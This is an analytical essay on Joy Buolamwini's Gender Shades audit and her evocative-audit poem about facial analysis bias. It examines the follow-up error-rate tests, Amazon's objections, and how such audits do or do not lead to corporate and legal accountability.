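This standpoint makes it easier to notice a problem but does not guarantee the right explanation. Collins cautions in her 1989 article against claiming that Black women have the best view of oppression, because "this simply may not be the case". She adds that they do not all see things alike, partly because they differ in class.

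Collins's earlier article also helps explain the poem's last line, "No label is worthy of our beauty." She argues that when Black women insist on defining themselves, the question changes from whether an image is accurate to who has the power to define people. If software described all six women correctly, Buolamwini would have no counter-demos, but Collins's question about who has that power would still apply.

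### What a recorded failure can establish

A genuine recording proves that a system failed on a particular input at least once, which is enough to refute a claim that the system works for everyone. Combined with testimony, it can also show what the failure was like for the person speaking. It cannot show how often such failures happen, especially if the maker tried many pictures and kept the worst results.

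If software mislabels 3 per cent of faces and its errors are independent, the chance that it mislabels at least one of 24 photographs is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 per cent. At 20.8 per cent, the error rate Gender Shades found for Microsoft on darker-skinned women, the chance is over 99 per cent. Someone making an evocative audit would therefore have a good chance of finding a failure in either product, and a viewer who saw only that failure would learn little about which product it came from. The viewer could judge much better by knowing how many of the 24 photographs were mislabelled.

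Williams and Obama are famous, so companies had plenty of photographs of them to learn from. Errors on their faces suggest that less photographed women may fare no better. But the pictures of Truth and Wells date from the early days of photography, and software built for modern images might struggle with anyone from that period. A comparison with white women photographed in the same decades would help separate the effect of a photograph's age from that of race, but all six women in the poem are Black.

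### Objections to art as an audit

Buolamwini chose her examples for effect, which a sceptic could object to. She moved from film characters to admired public figures because the first results only amused people. Companies also choose their demonstrations for effect, but combining their selected examples with hers does not make a fair test.

Bandy argues that small scale can be a strength, citing a single screenshot by the scholar Safiya Noble of Google's results for "black girls". According to Gaskins, the top results all led to pornography. Noble's case is stronger than the poem in one respect. A search engine may show similar results to everyone who types the same words, so one page can be evidence of a widespread harm, whereas the label "gentleman" appeared only to someone who had uploaded a picture of Truth.

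A single failure can also prompt a wider search, as the white mask did for Buolamwini. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) describes how ordinary users do this together, with one person noticing a harmful result and others contributing evidence for or against a pattern. It adds that users have often caught problems that formal audits struggle to detect. The poem contains an example in the answer "toupee", which Gender Shades could not record as an error because it sorted the software's answers into "male" and "female".

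Another objection is that art turns evidence into advocacy. Vecchione and colleagues trace audit studies to campaigns for social justice, so advocacy is not new to auditing, but that history doesn't show that emotion leaves the evidence intact. Keyes and Austin (2022) offer a better reply in *Feeling fixes*, where they argue that audits wrongly treat feeling as a failure of objectivity. They audited a dataset of more than a million images of 38 transgender people, which researchers had taken from YouTube videos to improve face recognition. Keyes and Austin, who are both trans, kept journals about their reactions and included them in the study.

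They also obtained about 90 emails through a public records request. The lead researcher had said that the videos' licences allowed reuse and that his team stopped sharing the dataset in 2014. Keyes and Austin could not find one video with such a licence, and the dataset was still online without a password in April 2021. Their distress helps explain why this mattered, but the findings rest on documents that readers can check even if they don't share that distress. The counter-demo in Buolamwini's poem likewise provides evidence that people can check whether or not they share her feelings.

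Some defenders judge audits by a different standard. Geiger and colleagues (2024) write that none of the audits they examined settled the dispute behind it, but that all could count as successes because they made room for wider concerns. This standard suits a poem that ends by rejecting labels, though it also makes success easy to claim. Ọnụọha sets artists a narrower task, saying in an interview with Navaroli (2025), in *Through to Thriving*, that they "bear witness" and that she does not expect an artist to draft a ban on facial recognition.

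Evocative audits can also hurt the people they are meant to defend. To expose a degrading label, the poem has to repeat it next to the woman's face. Buolamwini surrounds the labels with praise, which makes it harder to laugh at the women, but some viewers may remember "toupee" better than the tribute. Using photographs of famous women is easier to justify than using a private person's, but their fame also limits what the photographs can show about harm. A wrong label on a website does Oprah Winfrey very little harm, while a false match in a police search could put an unknown woman in jail.

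Buolamwini argues that these risks are worth accepting because art can explore the "emotional, societal, and historical connections" of algorithmic bias in ways that papers and statistics cannot (quoted in Asparagus Magazine's *AI has a Bias Problem. Could Art be the Solution?*). Schelenz (2025), in *Black feminism and Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a story about one person's experience can make that experience seem natural and inevitable, or hide differences among Black women, so she recommends telling such stories together with their history and politics. Buolamwini includes some of this context when she recalls lynching and asks whether there are "no words for our braids and our locks", but the poem does not explain how the software came to produce its labels.

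## How the two audits are meant to produce accountability

Buolamwini's thesis and the follow-up study to Gender Shades suggest how an audit could lead a company to change. Auditors measure how often a product fails for each group, send the results privately to the companies, and then publish them with the companies' names. A film or performance shows a wider public how the failures affect a person. Customers, journalists and lawmakers then pressure the companies, and the auditors test the products again to see whether anything has changed.

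The algorithmic audit provides measurements from before and after a company responds. The evocative audit is for people who could apply pressure but may never read a conference paper. In her abstract, Buolamwini calls the evidence from the two kinds of audit "complementary".

In Gender Shades, Buolamwini and Gebru defined accountability more narrowly, as reporting a system's performance on each subgroup and actively working to close any gaps. They thought it should also include consent and redress, but left these out of the paper. A company could meet their definition without speaking to anyone its software had mislabelled. The thesis also aims to engage the people affected, so by its standard equal error rates are not enough if those people have no say in how anyone uses the software.

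### The disclosure and the second test

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) describe how the Gender Shades team disclosed its results, and they test whether the companies improved. They compare the disclosure process to that of security researchers who find a software vulnerability, warn the company, allow time for a fix and then tell the public. On 19 December 2017, the auditors sent the paper to Microsoft, IBM and Face++ with the company names removed. The names became public on 9 February 2018, when the *New York Times* covered the study. A website, a video and charts explained the results to people without technical training.

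Raji and Buolamwini argue that naming several competitors at once helps. If one company fixes its product, the others look worse until they do the same. An audit that keeps the companies anonymous gives the public no company to pressure.

All three companies released new versions. Counting from the December notice, IBM took 66 days, Microsoft 189 and Face++ 190. On 21 August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran PPB through the new versions. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, a small face recognition company, neither of which Gender Shades had covered. The percentages of faces that the software mislabelled were:

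| Company | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, August 2018 | Everyone, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 4.4 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 | 6.6 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 | 8.7 |

The error rate for darker women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the three target companies. Raji and Buolamwini say this happened within seven months of the original audit, but they count from the December notice. The last update came more than a year after the original tests.

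IBM's own test of its new version gave an error rate of just 3.46 per cent for darker women because it counted only answers in which the software was at least 99 per cent confident. The IBM research team that rebuilt PPB found a rate of 17.5 per cent in the same month, which supports Raji and Buolamwini's figure.

The follow-up left out photographs in which the software found no face. A product that often failed to detect darker-skinned women could therefore look better than it was.

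### Did naming the companies make the difference?

Raji and Buolamwini conclude that the audit reduced disparities much more in the products it targeted than in the others. They can't establish this from their data, because they had no 2017 results for Amazon or Kairos, the companies the audit didn't target. Amazon's later error rate of 31 per cent for darker women could have been a fall from 50 per cent, for example, or a rise from 25. They acknowledge that they can't tell how fast the non-target products improved.

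The two non-target companies also make a poor control group. Raji and Buolamwini chose Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades, so that audit may already have influenced the company. They chose Amazon because it was promoting its software to police. Not all the target companies did clearly better, since IBM's error rate for darker women was much closer to Kairos's than to Microsoft's.

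The companies' own announcements provide better evidence. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they released their updates, so the audit probably influenced them, though they might have improved their products anyway. For Face++, the evidence is mostly timing, since Raji and Buolamwini looked only at English-language sources and found little response from the company.

The gains were largest for darker women, which could have been a response to the audit or the result of an ordinary upgrade, because the systems had made the most errors on darker women and almost none on lighter men. The companies may also have improved more on parliamentary portraits than on other photographs. The auditors had not given them PPB, but the paper contained enough information to rebuild it.

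A stronger study would test many companies first, choose at random which ones to name, and then test them all again.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the follow-up in January 2019. Matt Wood, who managed artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, called the paper misleading in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. Rekognition is Amazon's image analysis service. Wood mainly objected that the researchers had tested facial analysis, which estimates traits such as gender, and drawn conclusions about facial recognition. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, made the same objection to the news coverage in its *Note to Press* (2019).

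Wood was right that the two tasks need separate tests. Buolamwini replied that companies should test any system that analyses faces for bias, and that police could use gender labels to narrow a search. A group of researchers including Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio also defended her, writing that "bias found in one system is cause for concern in the other", as Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019) reports.

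The evaluation that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published later that year supports the researchers' concern about the industry, though it does not give an error rate for Rekognition. In one-to-one matching, false positive rates were 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

Wood also objected that the paper did not state a confidence threshold, and repeated Amazon's advice that police use 99 per cent. But at least one police customer, the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon, did not follow that advice. It told a reporter: "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." It later added that it used the software only for leads and that officers made the decisions. Both statements appear in Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations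 not followed*.

His point about the version tested was fairer. Amazon updated Rekognition in November 2018, after the August test, so the 31 per cent figure may not have applied to the newest version. Buolamwini asked how many customers had switched to it.

Finally, Wood cited Amazon's own test on 12,000 images of men and women from six ethnic groups, which showed no significant difference in accuracy. He did not publish the images or a separate error rate for darker-skinned women, so outsiders could not check whether the gap had closed. In a second test, Amazon compared parliamentary portraits with a million other faces and found no false matches at the 99 per cent threshold. Wood did not say how often the software missed a true match, or give results for the lower thresholds customers could choose.

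The dispute brought more people into the campaign against police use of Amazon's Rekognition. About 45 researchers signed an open letter asking Amazon to stop selling it to law enforcement, according to Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon's Rekognition*.

### What did the poem add?

The poem can't have caused IBM's update, because Buolamwini began the work that led to the poem after Gender Shades made the news, and IBM released its new version only two weeks after the *New York Times* article. Microsoft and Face++ updated their products in late June, so the poem had little time to influence them.

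The thesis's figure of over one million people reached is also hard to interpret. It did not change between MIT Media Lab's defence notice and the final abstract, although the number of audits fell from four to two, and neither version separates the poem's audience from that of Gender Shades. Someone moved by the poem could also have already heard about the problem elsewhere. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, prepared for the House Science Committee in June 2019, Buolamwini (2019) reports over a million views for her TED talk and press coverage of her research in more than 40 countries.

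Her testimony to the House Oversight Committee a month earlier, also titled *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, is better evidence that the two audits can work together. Buolamwini (2019) presents a chart of error rates and a screenshot of Microsoft's software describing Michelle Obama as a "young man", with a note linking to the full demonstration. She asked Congress to halt police adoption of facial recognition until it had put suitable rules in place. The committee received both kinds of evidence, but it is not possible to tell from the document which kind persuaded anyone.

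The testimony also includes stories of people hurt by misidentification. Amara Majeed, a student at Brown University, received death threats after facial recognition software wrongly identified her as a suspect in the 2019 Easter bombings in Sri Lanka. Her case shows the harm to a person without using a poem, so to find out what art adds, researchers would need to compare it with ordinary case histories as well as with statistics.

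Several official and activist documents drew on the algorithmic audit. Amazon shareholders cited Gender Shades when they asked the company to stop selling facial recognition to police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies. The study's influence is therefore easier to trace than the poem's, partly because people who write such letters usually cite research and may not mention a film that led them to it.

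The largest corporate changes came in June 2020, during protests for racial equity. IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until Congress regulated the technology. The protests best explain why all three acted then, two years after the poem. Buolamwini's work and the campaigns that used it may help explain why they acted on facial recognition in particular.

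Researchers could separate some of these influences by randomly assigning people to see the error rates, the poem, a news report or a case like Majeed's, then recording who contacted a representative or opposed a purchase. Interviews and internal emails could show what company executives were responding to.

### How often audits lead to change

Other research supports Buolamwini's claim that audits alone often fail to produce action. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, including Buolamwini and Raji, surveyed 152 people involved in auditing AI, 56 of whom had worked on audits themselves. Eighty per cent of the auditors had recommended changes that the system's owners did not make, and 89 per cent of respondents agreed that companies do not act on ethical problems without public pressure.

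The survey gives weaker support to the idea that art is the remedy. Auditors ranked companies' unwillingness to be audited and the cost of an audit as the biggest barriers, and 65 per cent said companies would not commit to fixing the problems they found. A film might help by making a company fear for its reputation, but a law or a lawsuit could help more directly. The survey paper cites the thesis on evocative audits, but the survey did not systematically include people who make them.

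*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic audit studies and also found that only some led to accountability. It treats Gender Shades as an exception. Academic audits tended to have more visible effects when they named their targets and drew attention from journalists, activists or regulators. Outside universities, journalists had the most impact, and civil society groups often succeeded through legal action. This supports the idea that auditors should do more than publish numbers, although journalists may have more impact partly because they choose the cases most likely to cause a scandal.

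The hiring company HireVue shows how much outside pressure can matter. It commissioned a consultancy to audit one of its tools, but announced an end to facial analysis only after a privacy group filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission.

Costanza-Chock and colleagues would change the law so that audits depend less on companies' goodwill. They make six recommendations:

1. Require companies that own or operate AI systems to undergo independent audits against clear standards.
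2. Tell people when an algorithm is making decisions about them.
3. Require the disclosure of key findings for peer review.
4. Consider real-world harm, including through a standard way to report incidents.
5. Involve the people most likely to be harmed.
6. Evaluate auditors and possibly accredit them.

The fourth and fifth would bring the thesis's concern for harm to people into formal audits. The fifth was more controversial among auditors than the first four. Of the auditors who answered the question, 41 per cent called such involvement critical, but only two people supplied documentation of it in practice.

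Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly "bias audit". The audit reports an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.8. American regulators use 0.8 as a rough threshold for possible discrimination, but the city's law does not require employers to meet it.

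Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits*, found 116 of these audits from employers and software vendors, published by November 2024. The audits covered only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. Fifty-three per cent contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, and 83 per cent lacked race or sex data for some applicants. At least one used randomly generated scores instead of applicants' real scores. When the study appeared in 2025, the researchers knew of no enforcement action under the law.

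New York required companies to conduct and publish audits, but not to fix what they found, and Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours just locating the results. Such a law still needs enforcement, or pressure from a public that can find the audits and use them.

*Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) shows with Gender Shades that an audit can open a wider dispute even when companies accept its findings. None of the audited companies contested the error rates, and Microsoft and IBM promised improvements. But critics then asked whether police should have the technology even if it worked.

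### When accuracy is not the problem

A more accurate system can be more useful for surveillance. Geiger and colleagues describe Hamid's (2020) argument that police deploy such systems disproportionately in minority neighbourhoods. The systems record more suspicious activity there, which leads to more policing and still more recorded crime. Better accuracy would not break this cycle, and could give police more reason to use the software.

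Correcting the errors can also harm people directly, because a company can close a gap in error rates by collecting more images of people without their consent. After Gender Shades, IBM built a more varied collection of faces using photographs from Flickr. The uploaders had allowed others to reuse the pictures, but had not agreed to their use in facial recognition.

Buolamwini accepts that accuracy is not enough. The Gender Shades website warned soon after publication that "even flawless facial analysis technology" could be abused, and that citizens should be able to decide whether anyone uses it. In *Amazon should halt use of facial recognition technology for policing*, her reply to the company, Buolamwini (2019) repeated that Amazon's services could be abused "regardless of accuracy". She asked Amazon to stop their use in policing and government surveillance, and to submit its models to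 NIST for testing. Her organisation had also helped launch the Safe Face Pledge, which prohibited lethal uses of facial analysis.

Her answer is consistent, but her audits support only part of it. A system's errors are a reason to stop using it, but that reason weakens as the system improves. According to Geiger and colleagues, a 2020 audit by Raji, Gebru and others found no significant differences by gender or skin colour in the systems that Gender Shades had tested. The evocative audit is similarly limited because it also depends on the system failing. Testimony about being watched could still show what an accurate system does to people, but it wouldn't be an evocative audit as the thesis defines it.

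In her testimony to the House Science Committee, Buolamwini looks beyond accuracy to what she calls "exclusion overhead", the extra time and effort a system requires of people it was not designed for. One transgender Uber driver reported more than 100 requests to verify their identity over 18 months. Drivers have to pull over for these checks, so they lose working time even when the check gives the right result.

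Her more recent campaigning on government face recognition puts more emphasis on consent. Design Matters' *Dr. Joy Buolamwini* is an interview from the five-year anniversary tour of *Coded Bias*, a documentary about her work. In it, she says of airport face scans, "You actually have the right to opt out, but most people don't know," because staff simply tell travellers to step up to the camera. Her objection would apply even if the scanner recognised everyone correctly.
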